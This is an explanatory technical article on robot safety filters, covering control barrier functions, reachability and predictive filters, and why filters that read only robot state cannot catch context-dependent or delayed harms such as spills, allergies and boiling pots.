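# What robot safety filters cannot express: harm defined by its consequences

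## What does a robot safety filter check, and what does it guarantee?

A robot safety filter is software that sits between the program choosing a robot's movements and the motors carrying them out. It uses a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings to predict whether each command would violate the filter's conditions. If not, the command goes through; otherwise the filter changes or replaces it. Engineers use these filters mostly to prevent collisions. A robot arm might carry a full cup of coffee across a desk and over an open laptop. If the arm keeps half a metre above the laptop, stays under its speed limit and comes nowhere near the person in the chair, it meets every condition in the filter, even if coffee drips from the cup into the keyboard.

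A robot's policy is the program that chooses its movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks trained on human demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into motion commands. This training puts no hard limit on what the network will output when, say, a vase is in the way. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that supplies such a limit. It takes the current state and the proposed action, and returns the closest action that meets the safety requirement. The policy needs no retraining. Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that the same filter can also supervise a classical planner or a human operator.

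*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the filter into a monitor that checks whether a proposed command preserves safety, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe on its own, and a rule for intervening. The most common example of a fallback policy, also called a backup policy, is braking to a halt.

The variables in the monitor's model determine what it can check. The robot state consists of the variables that describe the robot itself, such as joint angles, velocities and distances to obstacles. In Wang and colleagues' running example, a small vehicle on a race track, the whole state is five numbers: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. The world state is the robot state plus everything else that affects the outcome, including objects, their contents, people and running processes. In the coffee scene,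 the elbow angle is part of the robot state, but the coffee level is part of only the world state.

The designer then defines a failure set, which contains the states the filter must keep the system out of. For the race-track vehicle, these are all states off the track or outside the speed and turning limits. For an arm, they are usually all postures in which some link touches an obstacle or comes too close to one. Damage to a laptop is a consequence-level harm, meaning harm defined by what the robot's action does to people, animals or property, whatever the robot's own state. When an arm's elbow strikes somebody in the face, the arm is in the failure set and the person suffers a consequence-level harm. Most work on filters concerns this overlap, which does not include the spilled coffee.

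### Why distance alone is not enough

A robot can be clear of every obstacle and still be unable to avoid a collision. Derajić shows this with a robot that drives straight at a wall. At speed v and with a maximum deceleration a, it needs a braking distance of v²/(2a), which is 2 metres at 2 m/s and 1 m/s². If the wall is 1.5 metres away, no command can prevent the crash.

A filter therefore has to keep the robot within a smaller region than the set of all collision-free states. This region must be an invariant set, meaning that once the system is inside, suitable commands can keep it there forever. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) treats invariance as central to safety in this sense. The largest invariant set that avoids failure is called the maximal safe set. For the robot and the wall, it contains every state in front of the wall in which the robot is standing still, moving away,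 or approaching with at least its braking distance left.

Checking invariance directly would mean examining every possible future. Nagumo's theorem, a classical result, shows that it is enough to check the edge of the set. If, at every point on the edge, some available command moves the state inward or along the edge, the system can stay inside the set forever. A computer therefore only needs to check the present instant, which it can do many times a second.

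### The barrier condition

A control barrier function (CBF) puts this result to work. It is a function h of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and zero on its edge, and whose permitted rate of decrease shrinks as the edge nears. Nagumo's theorem by itself requires only that h must not fall when h = 0. A filter built on that alone would let the robot rush at the edge at full speed and then demand an instant stop. The CBF condition extends the requirement to the interior:

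dh/dt ≥ −γh

Here γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it must not fall at all. In the worst permitted case, h falls exactly at the limit and equals h(0)·e^(−γt), which approaches zero without reaching it. Any motion that obeys the inequality keeps h on or above that curve, so the system stays safe. The general theory allows other increasing functions of h in place of γh, but the linear form is common in practice.

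Suppose an arm must stay 0.3 metres from an obstacle that does not move. Let d be the distance between them, set h = d − 0.3, and choose γ = 2 per second. When the arm approaches at speed v, h falls at rate v, so the condition reads

v ≤ 2(d − 0.3)

At a distance of 0.8 metres, the arm may approach at up to 1.0 m/s. At 0.4 metres the limit is 0.2 m/s, and at 0.3 metres the arm must stop approaching. If the arm starts at 0.8 metres and always approaches at the maximum permitted speed, its margin from the 0.3-metre stopping distance shrinks from 50 centimetres to about 7 in the first second and to less than 1 in the next. A smaller γ lowers the permitted speed. With γ = 1, the limit at 0.8 metres would be 0.5 m/s.

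The filter still has to turn a forbidden command into a permitted one. It solves a small optimisation problem at each control step, finding the command u that

minimises ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

For most robot models, the command enters the equations of motion linearly. The constraint is then linear in u, and the problem becomes a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. Suppose the arm is 0.4 metres from the obstacle and the policy commands 0.6 m/s towards it and 0.5 m/s sideways. The filter replaces this with the nearest permitted command, which is 0.2 m/s towards the obstacle and still 0.5 m/s sideways. If the policy had commanded only 0.1 m/s towards the obstacle, the filter would have changed nothing.

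This example assumes that the arm reaches a commanded velocity instantly, but real motors deliver limited force. If the same arm is 0.8 metres from the obstacle, approaching at the permitted 1.0 m/s, and can decelerate at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 1 metre to stop. The inequality holds even though a collision is already certain. The formal definition of a CBF therefore requires that at every safe state some command within the actuator limits satisfies the condition. Distance minus a constant does not meet this requirement for a robot whose command is an acceleration. Finding an h that does is the hard part of the method, and Wang and colleagues note that no universal recipe exists.

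### Reachability, prediction and backup policies

Reachability analysis constructs the missing function by working backwards from failure. It finds the states that lead into the failure set whatever the robot does. These states form the backward reachable tube, and from any state outside it, the robot can still avoid failure. The usual technique, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, gives each state a value equal to the smallest safety margin along the future motion if the robot acts to keep that margin as large as possible. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable.

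For straight-line braking, the value is the present margin minus the braking distance. The arm with weak brakes has a margin of 0.5 metres and a braking distance of 1.0 metres, so its value is −0.5 metres. With a deceleration of 2 m/s², the braking distance would be 0.25 metres and the value +0.25 metres. A filter can let the policy run unchanged until the value reaches zero, then apply the best evasive command. This filter interferes as rarely as possible, but Wang and colleagues warn that the abrupt switching can make the robot jerk back and forth when the policy keeps driving it to that limit.

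Standard solvers scale poorly because they divide the state space into a grid that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Derajić puts the practical limit at roughly five or six variables. An arm with seven joints has fourteen, an angle and a velocity for each joint, so engineers use approximations, learned value functions or other kinds of filter for arms.

A predictive safety filter avoids computing the whole set in advance. For each proposed command, it simulates the motion over a prediction horizon, perhaps a second or two, and looks for a plan that stays clear of the failure set. The plan must also end in a terminal safe set, where the robot can remain safe indefinitely. Without this requirement, a plan could satisfy every constraint for two seconds and end at high speed just short of a wall. In a room where nothing else moves, the simplest terminal safe set is the set of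 all collision-free states in which the robot is at rest.

The filter passes a command only if it finds such a plan for the state after the command, and it stores that plan. If the search fails at the next step, the robot carries out the stored plan, which ends in the terminal set. The robot therefore always has a verified plan to follow, provided it had one at the start.

In an experiment in *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026), the choice of backup policy changed how often a robot arm completed its task. The filter samples joint angles near the arm's current posture, finds a region that is very probably free of collisions, and shrinks the policy's actions to fit it. If the search runs out of time, the backup policy moves the arm towards the middle of the best region found so far. In a simulated task of picking a can out of a cluttered bin, the arm succeeded in 66 percent of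 episodes with this backup policy, but in 44 percent when the backup was to stop. Stopping did worse because the arm came to rest close to obstacles and stayed there.

### Collision envelopes around people

Stopping also fails as a backup when something is moving towards the robot. Where people share the space, engineers commonly surround the robot with a collision envelope, a protective separation distance large enough for the robot to come to rest before contact. Safety standards for industrial robots contain rules of this type. The distance adds up everything that can close the gap between the moment a sensor detects the person and the moment the robot stands still:

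S = v_h(t_r + t_b) + v_r·t_r + v_r²/(2a) + C

The person's speed is v_h, the robot's speed is v_r, the system's reaction time is t_r and the braking time is t_b. C is an allowance for measurement error and the reach of an outstretched hand. For example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1.0 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm then decelerates at 2 m/s², so braking takes 0.5 seconds. The person covers 0.96 metres in the 0.6 seconds before the arm stops. The arm covers 0.1 metres during the reaction time and 0.25 metres while braking. The total is 1.31 metres before adding C.

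The barrier condition handles a moving person similarly, by including their motion in dh/dt. In the earlier example, h may fall at no more than 1.0 m/s when the distance is 0.8 metres. If a person approaches at 1.6 m/s, the arm must therefore back away at 0.6 m/s or more. If it cannot, because a wall is behind it or its motors are too slow, no permitted command exists.

Both calculations depend on the assumed human speed. If the person lunges at 2.5 m/s, the required separation rises from 1.31 to 1.85 metres, and the smaller envelope no longer prevents contact.

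### The exact guarantee

All these filters guarantee that the modelled state never enters the failure set, provided that the system starts inside the safe set and that the model of its motion, the measurements and the actuator limits are as assumed.

Derajić lists three premises for a CBF filter's guarantee. The function h must satisfy the barrier condition with commands the motors can deliver, the optimisation must have a solution at every step, and the set that h marks as safe must contain no failure states. Engineers often relax the second premise by letting the optimisation violate the constraint slightly, at a penalty, so that it always returns a command. The guarantee then applies only while the violation is zero.

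Deployed systems rarely meet all the conditions. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a filter that protects the gripper, wrist and forearm of an arm controlled by a VLA policy. In theory, the filter preserves the safe set if the hazard stays fixed, the state and geometry are exact, and the commands update continuously. In the real system, a depth camera estimates the hazard's shape once at the start, an image tracker updates its position every fifth control step, and each command stays constant until the next. If the optimisation has no solution, the system sends the policy's original command to the motors. The paper therefore presents the drop in collisions as an empirical result. On a physical arm, collisions fell from 11 of 16 episodes to 3 of 16.

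Better cameras, faster loops and tighter error bounds can narrow that gap between theory and machine, but they don't address the risk of spilling the coffee. With the cup half a metre above the laptop, h = 0.2 metres. Moving the arm level across the desk doesn't change h, so the filter passes every command unaltered. The guarantee's premises are true, and so is its conclusion that the modelled state never enters the failure set. But the model has no variable for liquid, so the guarantee doesn't cover spills. Some newer filters add objects and their properties to the state, which lets their guarantees cover more, but still only what is in the model.

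### What current filters achieve on real arms

*Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues, 2026) presents a control barrier function (CBF) filter for the whole body of a seven-joint Franka arm. Earlier CBF filters enforced the barrier condition only at chosen points on the arm, so their proofs did not cover the surface in between. Wilkinson and colleagues chose 30 points so that every spot on the arm is within 10 centimetres of one of them, then enlarged every obstacle by 10 centimetres. If all 30 points stay out of the enlarged obstacles, the entire arm stays out of the real ones.

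The filter adjusted joint velocities 50 to 100 times a second. An operator tried to steer the arm into boxes and spheres, but h remained positive at all the points. In another test, a second robot arm with a ball attached moved into the workspace, sometimes pushed by hand, and the Franka arm moved out of its way. The filter still let the Franka arm move freely enough to complete 25 trips back and forth between two points among the static obstacles in under four minutes.

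However, the test conditions were favourable. The filter received the second arm's position from that arm's own joint sensors, which are far more accurate than a camera's view of a person. Wilkinson and colleagues also state that avoidance works only up to a certain obstacle speed, that the arm must track the commanded velocities accurately, and that no command can protect the arm's bolted-down base from an obstacle heading straight for it.

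Beaudin and colleagues tested their filter on a real arm, using an image-based policy trained to put an object into a bin. They placed a cylinder in the arm's usual path and ran the policy 25 times with the filter and 25 times without it. Without the filter, the arm hit something in every run and completed the task in 52 percent of them. With the filter, it never collided and completed the task in 44 percent of runs, but successful runs took 97 seconds on average instead of 54. Twenty-five runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of around one in ten, so the experiment supports the filter but doesn't establish how reliable it is. The formal guarantee is that, with high confidence, at most 2 percent of the region the filter treats as safe is in collision. It covers only scenes in which obstacles don't move between updates.

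Part of the performance loss occurs because the filter's corrections can push the robot into positions that never occurred in the demonstrations, where the policy's next commands become unreliable. Huang and colleagues reduced this problem by collecting demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths. When obstacles blocked the usual path, up to 90 percent of runs were then both safe and successful, compared with none for the original policies.

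In all of these experiments, "safe" means free of unwanted contact. The filter of Beaudin and colleagues relies on a function that takes a posture and a scene and returns 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Physics simulators already provide this function. Beaudin and colleagues name "not spilling liquid" as a kind of safety for which no one has yet found a function that is fast enough to evaluate.

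## Why can the same motion be harmless in one room and injurious in another?

Suppose a robot arm carries a dripping cup of coffee along the same path on two days, with the same joint angles and speeds. On Monday the path crosses a plastic tray, and on Tuesday it crosses an open laptop of the same size in the same place. The tray only needs wiping, but the laptop stops working. This harm is context-dependent, meaning that a motion causes it in one setting but the identical motion does not in another. The robot state, including the arm's distance to the nearest surface, is the same on both days, so a filter that reads only that state receives the same input.

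### The indistinguishability argument

A filter's decision is a function r(o(x), u), where x is the world state, o(x) the description of it that the filter receives, and u the proposed command. Now take two world states with o(x₁) = o(x₂), and a command that does harm in x₁ but not in x₂. Then

r(o(x₁), u) = r(o(x₂), u)

However the designer builds the filter, it is wrong in one of the two states, because passing the command permits the harm in x₁ and blocking it stops a harmless command in x₂.

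Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) give this proof for latent safety filters in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. These filters work on the internal representation of a world model, a neural network that predicts what will follow from each action. The network's encoder compresses camera images and other sensor data into a list of numbers called the latent. All the physical states that produce the same latent form a fiber. A fiber is contaminated for an action if the action is safe in some of the fiber's states and hazardous in others. Any filter that decides from the latent and the action alone is wrong in at least one state of a contaminated fiber.

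Mootz and colleagues don't extend the result to filters that read only robot state, but the extension is a short inference because the proof uses nothing specific to neural networks. It requires only that the decision depend on x through o(x). In a typical collision filter, o keeps only the robot state, so o(x) is the same for the tray and the laptop. Better joint sensors or a faster processor would not help the filter distinguish them.

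Many filters correct a command instead of refusing it, but the corrected command is also the same on both days. If the filter steers the cup around the whole area, the laptop stays dry, but on Monday the robot makes an unnecessary detour around a tray.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a version that covers noisy sensors and filters that decide partly at random. Let m be the probability that the filter passes the harmful command in x₁, and q the probability that it refuses the same command in x₂. Let δ be the total variation distance between the sensor readings in the two states, which is the largest difference in probability that any set of readings can have between them. It is 0 if the readings carry no information about which state is the real one, and 1 if they settle the matter. Since the decision depends only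 on the readings and on chance, the probability of passing the command can differ between the two states by at most δ. So 1 − q ≤ m + δ, or

m + q + δ ≥ 1

If the filter uses only the robot's state, δ = 0 for the tray and the laptop, so a filter that allows only 2 percent of the harmful motions must refuse at least 98 percent of the harmless ones. Adding a detector that fires in 95 percent of cases with a laptop and 5 percent of cases with a tray raises δ to 0.9, and the two error rates can then total as little as 10 percent. A filter that refuses whenever the detector fires reaches this minimum, allowing 5 percent of the harmful motions and refusing 5 percent of the harmless ones.

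Wan and colleagues trace the basic idea to control theory of the 1980s, which established that a supervisor cannot meet a specification if two event sequences it can't distinguish call for conflicting decisions. They also describe three options for designers when the readings don't show whether the state is harmful. Designers can exclude the harmful state in advance, as a factory does by keeping laptops out of a robot's fenced cell. They can let the filter pass only commands that are safe in both states, such as the detour, or they can hand control to the backup policy. A home offers few chances to exclude anything in advance, so a filter there mostly has to handle the ambiguity by blocking some harmless motions.

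### How many harmless motions must the filter refuse?

Mootz and colleagues estimate the size of this problem from recorded data. Each record, or transition, contains a situation, an action and a label for the outcome. They group transitions with similar latents and actions into cells, because two recorded situations almost never have exactly the same latent. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains at least one hazardous transition.

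If a filter gives one decision per cell and misses no recorded hazard, it must refuse at least this share of the safe transitions. To prove it, let cell j contain aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. The filter has to refuse every cell with bⱼ ≥ 1, and in each of those cells it also refuses the aⱼ safe transitions. The share of safe transitions it refuses is therefore at least

(sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

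which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly these cells refuses exactly this share, so the bound cannot be tightened.

In an invented example, a robot makes 1,000 carrying motions with identical robot state and command, 900 over a tray and 100 over a laptop. All 1,000 fall into one cell, so every harmless motion shares a cell with hazardous ones and the overlap is 100 percent. The filter can either refuse all the motions, including the 900 harmless ones, or pass them all, which ruins 100 laptops.

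Adding a camera that flags 150 of the motions as possibly crossing a laptop, including all 100 that do, reduces the overlap to 50/900, or about 6 percent. The flagged cell contains 100 hazards and 50 safe motions, and the other contains only the remaining 850 safe motions. But if the camera misses a single laptop, that hazard joins the 850 safe motions and the overlap returns to 100 percent. A filter that tolerates the one miss still refuses only 50 safe motions. Overlap is a strict measure, and practical filters usually accept a small rate of misses.

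### The navigation experiment

Mootz and colleagues compared three latents in a simulated maze. A planner pushes a ball through a U-shaped corridor with a block in one of seven places. The encoders receive the ball's position and velocity and two consecutive camera images, but only the images show the block. Each action is a series of five pushes, and if the filter refuses an action, the ball brakes instead. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, and about 17 percent of the actions were hazards.

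The planner latent came from a world model that the researchers trained without safety labels. For the jointly trained latent, they added label prediction to the same model's training. The safety latent came from a small, separate encoder that they trained on the labels alone. They trained the same kind of classifier on each latent and set its threshold so that a new hazard would have at most a 2 percent chance of passing.

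| Latent | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards passed | Scene pairs separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 0% |
| Jointly trained | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 10% |
| Safety | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 86% |

Each scene pair recreates the Monday and Tuesday example as an experiment. The ball, its velocity and the action are the same in both scenes, but the block stands in a different place, so the action is hazardous in only one. With the planner latent, the filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and passed it in both scenes of the other 116. It therefore made one error in each of the 600 pairs, refusing 484 harmless actions and passing 116 hazardous ones.

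The block was visible in the images, but the encoder had discarded it. Training for other goals can easily cause this. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a representation can be sufficient to reconstruct images or earn a good average reward and still lack the information needed to predict a hazard.

All three filters met the target of passing about 2 percent of hazards overall. Most hazards involved the fixed walls, which a filter can anticipate from the ball's position. The filter on the planner latent still passed 15 percent of the hazards that the block caused. A filter can therefore meet an average guarantee while missing a much higher share of the hazards that depend on context.

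The closest equivalent to a robot-state filter was a reference classifier that received only the ball's position and velocity. It rejected 56 percent of safe actions at the same 2 percent setting. The same type of classifier rejected 26 percent when it also received the block's position.

The researchers also ran the planner with each filter in 150 episodes, 109 of which had a reachable goal. Without a filter, the ball reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 48 percent of all episodes ended in a contact. With the filter on the safety latent, the ball still reached 72 percent of those goals, and contacts fell to about 7 percent. With the filter on the planner latent, it reached only 39 percent because the filter stopped it too often.

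Mootz and colleagues stress that the filters in this experiment can refuse a smaller share of safe actions than the overlap. Their classifiers use the latent itself instead of a cell number, so they can separate safe actions from hazards within a cell. They are also allowed to miss 2 percent of hazards. This is why the filter on the planner latent could refuse as few as 30 percent of safe actions when the overlap was 96 to 97 percent. Overlap depends on cell size. With twice as many latent cells, it was about 85 percent for the planner latent and 37 percent for the safety latent.

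The refusal rates also reflect the quality of the training. The filter on the safety latent refused fewer safe actions than the classifier that had the block's exact position. The comparison comes from one simulated maze and one world model. However, even a perfect classifier cannot distinguish two situations whose latents are identical.

### Three cases and their missing variables

Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, imagine a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the edge of the table. The robot can keep its arm well away from the pitcher and still drag it to the floor. The missing variable is whether the cord connects the lamp to the pitcher. Adding the pitcher's position to the state doesn't capture this relation, because both objects can be in the same places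 with the cord free.

Tsai and colleagues propose a test that keeps the request and both positions fixed and varies only whether moving the lamp would pull the pitcher. The test recreates the two states of the indistinguishability argument on a real table. A robot that represents the cord could still fail by mispredicting the pull or deriving the wrong constraint from it. If the robot can't see whether the cord passes through the handle, they recommend having it look from another angle or ask the user. In Wan and colleagues' terms, both actions raise δ before the robot moves anything.

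*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) mentions a robot that serves peanuts to someone who is allergic to them. The missing variable here is the allergy, since the bowl, the arm's path and the guest's appearance can be the same with or without it. Mootz and colleagues also prove that if two states produce the same sensor data, every encoder that works from those data gives them the same latent. A better encoder could recover the block in the maze, but no encoder can detect an allergy that makes no difference to the image. The robot must get this information from another source, such as a household record or an answer to a question. The harm also begins only after the guest has eaten, which is a separate difficulty. Sinha and colleagues' example of handing an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old is easier to recognize as dangerous, because a camera can usually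 show that the recipient is an infant.

Carrying a cup over electronics is hazardous if the cup holds water and harmless if it is empty, so the motion alone does not determine the risk. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) describes the general problem. A robot acts on its surroundings through the object it holds, so safety depends on how that object relates to the others in the scene.

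In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested such a case on a real robot arm. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice, and spilling rice counted as a failure. One filter used only a camera on the wrist, while another also used a touch sensor on the finger. At first, the camera-only model underestimated the risk, predicting a spill probability below 20 percent for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill.

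Kim and colleagues then used recorded spills to adjust each filter's threshold, and tested each filter 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one. Each filter allowed a spill in 14 percent of the runs with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, the camera-only filter allowed the harmless pouring motion in 18 percent of runs, compared with 60 percent for the filter with touch. The adjustment made the camera-only filter safer mainly by making it refuse most pours, including harmless ones.

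These numbers fit Wan and colleagues' inequality. The camera-only filter's two error rates, 14 and 82 percent, add up to 96 percent, close to the 100 percent expected when readings carry no information. With touch, they add up to 54 percent, so if the measured rates are accurate, the touch filter's readings must differ between full and empty bottles by a δ of at least 0.46. With 50 runs per condition, the rates are uncertain by more than 10 percentage points in either direction, but the difference between 18 and 60 percent is too large to be noise.

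### Can a larger state solve the problem?

A defender of safety filters can reply that each of these cases shows only that the state variables were badly chosen. The failure set can be any set of states, and neither the barrier condition nor reachability analysis requires the variables to be geometric. Sinha and colleagues themselves define physical safety as avoiding an unsafe set of physical states of the robot and its environment, and the environment can include the coffee.

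To account for the coffee, let c be 1 if the cup contains liquid and 0 if it is empty, and let s be the horizontal distance between the cup and the laptop. The failure set contains all states with c = 1 and s < 0.1 metres. An empty cup is never in this set, so the filter passes every motion. For a cup containing liquid, the filter uses h = s − 0.1 and γ = 2 per second. The cup may then approach the laptop at up to 0.4 m/s when it is 0.3 metres away, and must stop approaching at 0.1 metres. The calculation is the same as for an arm and an obstacle, but it now prevents coffee that drips straight down from landing on the keyboard.

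The reply is correct. What a filter cannot express always depends on the chosen state, and the designer can expand that state to include the contents of a cup, a caught cord or an allergy. Engineers have already built semantic filters that do this for selected hazards. But the designer still has to think of each variable, and the robot has to obtain its value. Twenty yes-or-no properties give more than a million combinations. Sinha and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to define a state space that captures both the meaning and the physics of a scene, and infeasible to list all the constraints that this meaning implies.

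**Past events** can enter the state in the same way. In program verification, a variable added to record the past is called a history variable. *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+* (Lamport and Merz, 2017) gives the example of a server that receives whole numbers one at a time and reports whether each is the largest or smallest so far. The answer depends on all the earlier numbers, but the server only needs to store their minimum and maximum. Similarly, a robot can obey the rule "don't use a dirty cloth on the furniture" by storing one bit per cloth.

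That information has to be accurate, though. In another scenario from Tsai and colleagues, a robot wipes up paint with a dark cloth and is interrupted while rinsing it. Later, someone asks the robot to wipe a light-coloured chair. The cloth is folded, so the robot can't see whether paint remains, and a "cleaned" entry in the task log doesn't prove that the cloth is clean. Tsai and colleagues would keep the restriction until the robot has checked the cloth.

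Memory does not help when the hidden variable has never affected a sensor reading. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) construct a system with two variables, x₁ and x₂, in which the encoder keeps only x₁. The hidden x₂ grows exponentially from any positive starting value and never influences x₁. The system stays safe if x₂ starts at zero, but if x₂ starts even slightly above zero, the system becomes more and more unsafe without limit. Both runs produce the same latents and commands at every instant, so a monitor with a complete record of them cannot tell the two runs apart. The remedy is to change what the encoder keeps. If the hidden variable shrinks on its own instead of growing, they prove that, under further conditions, a finite extra safety margin is enough.

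**Other people's future actions** are harder to add because they haven't happened yet when the filter decides. Two children may stand in the same place with the same posture, and only one will grab the cup two seconds later. Variables for posture, gaze and past behaviour can improve a forecast but can't make it certain. Lamport and Merz also describe prophecy variables, which predict a system's future behaviour. These are useful in a proof, where the analyst reasons about complete sequences of events, but a robot partway through a sequence can only forecast the rest.

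Collision envelopes avoid this problem by assuming a maximum walking speed. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats the problem more generally, as a game between a person and an AI system, and proposes safety filters based on that game. The filter here needs a larger state and an assumption about how people may behave. The more behaviour it allows for, the more harmless motions it rejects.

**Alternative courses of events** matter whenever harm means making someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose a robot moves a vase from a shelf to a table, where a cat knocks it over and breaks it. If the shelf was about to collapse, the vase would have broken anyway. Even a complete record of what happened to the vase doesn't include what would have happened on the shelf. To predict that, the robot needs a model it can run from the earlier state with a different action, and someone has to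 decide which action to compare against.

A related result comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a numerical reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does. They find that standard rewards, which depend only on the current step, cannot express most such tasks. Their theorem doesn't transfer directly to safety filters, but the difficulty is similar.

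**Intent** exists at the moment of decision, so a designer could in principle give it a variable, but the robot can infer its value only from what the user says and does. Sinha and colleagues describe misuse ranging from users who test whether a robot will obey a mildly unsafe request to attackers who use it as a weapon. Someone who plans harm can word a request exactly as a harmless user would, which keeps δ close to zero however many variables the designer adds.

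## What happens to harm that comes after the filter has approved the motion?

A household robot puts a pan of soup on the hob, turns the knob to high and leaves to fold laundry. Eight minutes later the soup boils over. The arm never came near a person or an obstacle, so the safety filter approved every command.

One explanation is that the filter predicts only the near future. Its prediction horizon is 2 seconds, and the soup boils over 8 minutes later. Another explanation is that the filter's model contains neither soup nor heat. The two problems are easy to confuse, but they need different repairs, and the basic fault here is the missing heat.

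### Would a longer prediction horizon help?

Within the limits of its model, a predictive filter's guarantee lasts indefinitely, however short the horizon, because every plan the filter accepts must end in the terminal safe set. Shortening the horizon makes the filter refuse more commands, because fewer plans reach that set in time, but it doesn't let unsafe commands through. A control barrier function has no horizon to limit its guarantee.

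Extending the filter's horizon to 8 minutes would not keep the soup from being ruined either if the filter's model contains only joint angles, velocities and obstacles. The filter would simulate all 8 minutes of laundry folding, find no collisions and approve the plan, because the soup is not in the model.

Now add the soup's temperature T to the state. Suppose the soup starts at 20 °C, warms by 10 °C a minute and boils over at 100 °C. The usual terminal set, in which the robot is simply at rest, no longer works, because the soup keeps heating while the robot rests. The terminal set must now require that the hob is off, and a robot that leaves the kitchen needs a plan for getting back to the knob in time. If the way back takes t minutes, the remaining margin in degrees is

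h = (100 − T) − 10t

The return time is like an arm's braking distance. A robot 1.5 minutes away must set off by the time the soup reaches 85 °C, or earlier if the hob stays hot after the robot turns it off.

This h can serve as a control barrier function. While the robot stays still, h falls by 10 °C a minute. If the robot drives away from the hob at full speed, h falls by 20 °C a minute, and if it returns at full speed, h stays constant. With γ = 0.5 per minute, h may fall by at most h/2 each minute. At h = 40, the robot may move in any direction at any speed. At h = 20, it may stay where it is but not move farther away, and at h = 10, it must return at half speed or more.

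A predictive filter with the same model needs a horizon long enough for the robot to return and remove the hazard, which is 90 seconds in this example, rather than the full 8 minutes. With a horizon of 2 seconds, the filter would never let the gripper move more than 2 seconds away from the knob. A longer horizon therefore helps once the model includes temperature as a state, provided the robot can measure the temperature or estimate it cautiously.

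### How does harm arrive after the motion has ended?

Sinha and colleagues place safety requirements on a spectrum according to how much the judgement depends on context and how much time passes between a violation and its effect. They argue that the delay is longer for semantic constraints, which depend on what things are and what they are for. In one of their examples, a robot leaves a blanket on a space heater. The robot violates the constraint as soon as it lets go, but the fire may start much later.

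Their argument rests on examples, not measurements, and whether a hazard is semantic does not always determine how soon it causes harm. Handing someone a knife blade first is a semantic hazard that can injure at once, whereas the soup follows simple physics but takes minutes to boil over. A delay also gives the robot time to lift the blanket off again, if it still has a reason to check.

The variable the filter lacks depends on how the harm happens. In the soup example, a physical process continues after the robot has left. The same is true of a bath left with the tap open, where the missing variable is the water level.

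An object can also do harm without any running process if the robot leaves it where people walk. Suppose a robot sets a laundry basket on the stairs to free its gripper, then leaves to handle a new request. Nobody is nearby, so the robot does not violate its collision envelope. If residents use the stairs 20 times a day and overlook the basket once in every 100 trips, the probability that someone overlooks it within a day is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. The filter has no variables for the basket's position on a walking route or the number of people who will use that route. The designer can avoid forecasting by forbidding the robot to let go of anything on a stair. That rule needs only a check at the moment of release, but it also blocks harmless actions, such as setting the basket down for ten seconds to open a door.

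Contamination travels from one task to the next. A robot cuts raw chicken and puts the knife down. An hour later, someone asks for a salad, the robot slices tomatoes with the same knife, and the people who eat them fall ill a day or two later. As with the paint-stained cloth, the state has to mark the knife as dirty, but here the mark also has to spread on contact. If the knife touched the chopping board, and the gripper touched the chicken and then the tap, the state has to mark all four objects.

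Tsai and colleagues argue that a robot's safety obligations must persist until its surroundings are safe, because finishing, cancelling or switching a task doesn't undo what the robot has already done. For instance, a robot that abandons a delivery while holding a full container still has to put the container down safely. A robot's memory may make this requirement harder to meet, because a memory designed for completing tasks can delete a fact once it no longer helps with the current one. A robot slicing a tomato could lose the record that it had handled raw chicken, because that fact doesn't affect how to slice the tomato.

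Tsai and colleagues propose storing each restriction with the object it concerns, the evidence for its current status and the evidence that would lift it. They have not tested the proposal, and the evidence may be hard to obtain. They note that temporal logic can express rules that track history this way, and that SafeManip, an existing benchmark, already includes a rule against touching a clean surface with a contaminated tool. But SafeManip gets the tool's status from a simulator, which a robot in a real kitchen would not have.

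In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) survey the safety of robots that handle objects over many steps. They point out that an early error in recognising an object or planning a task may have no effect until a later interaction triggers a failure. For example, a robot could put drain cleaner on the shelf with the cooking oils. Each of its movements would be competent, and nothing would go wrong until someone started to cook.

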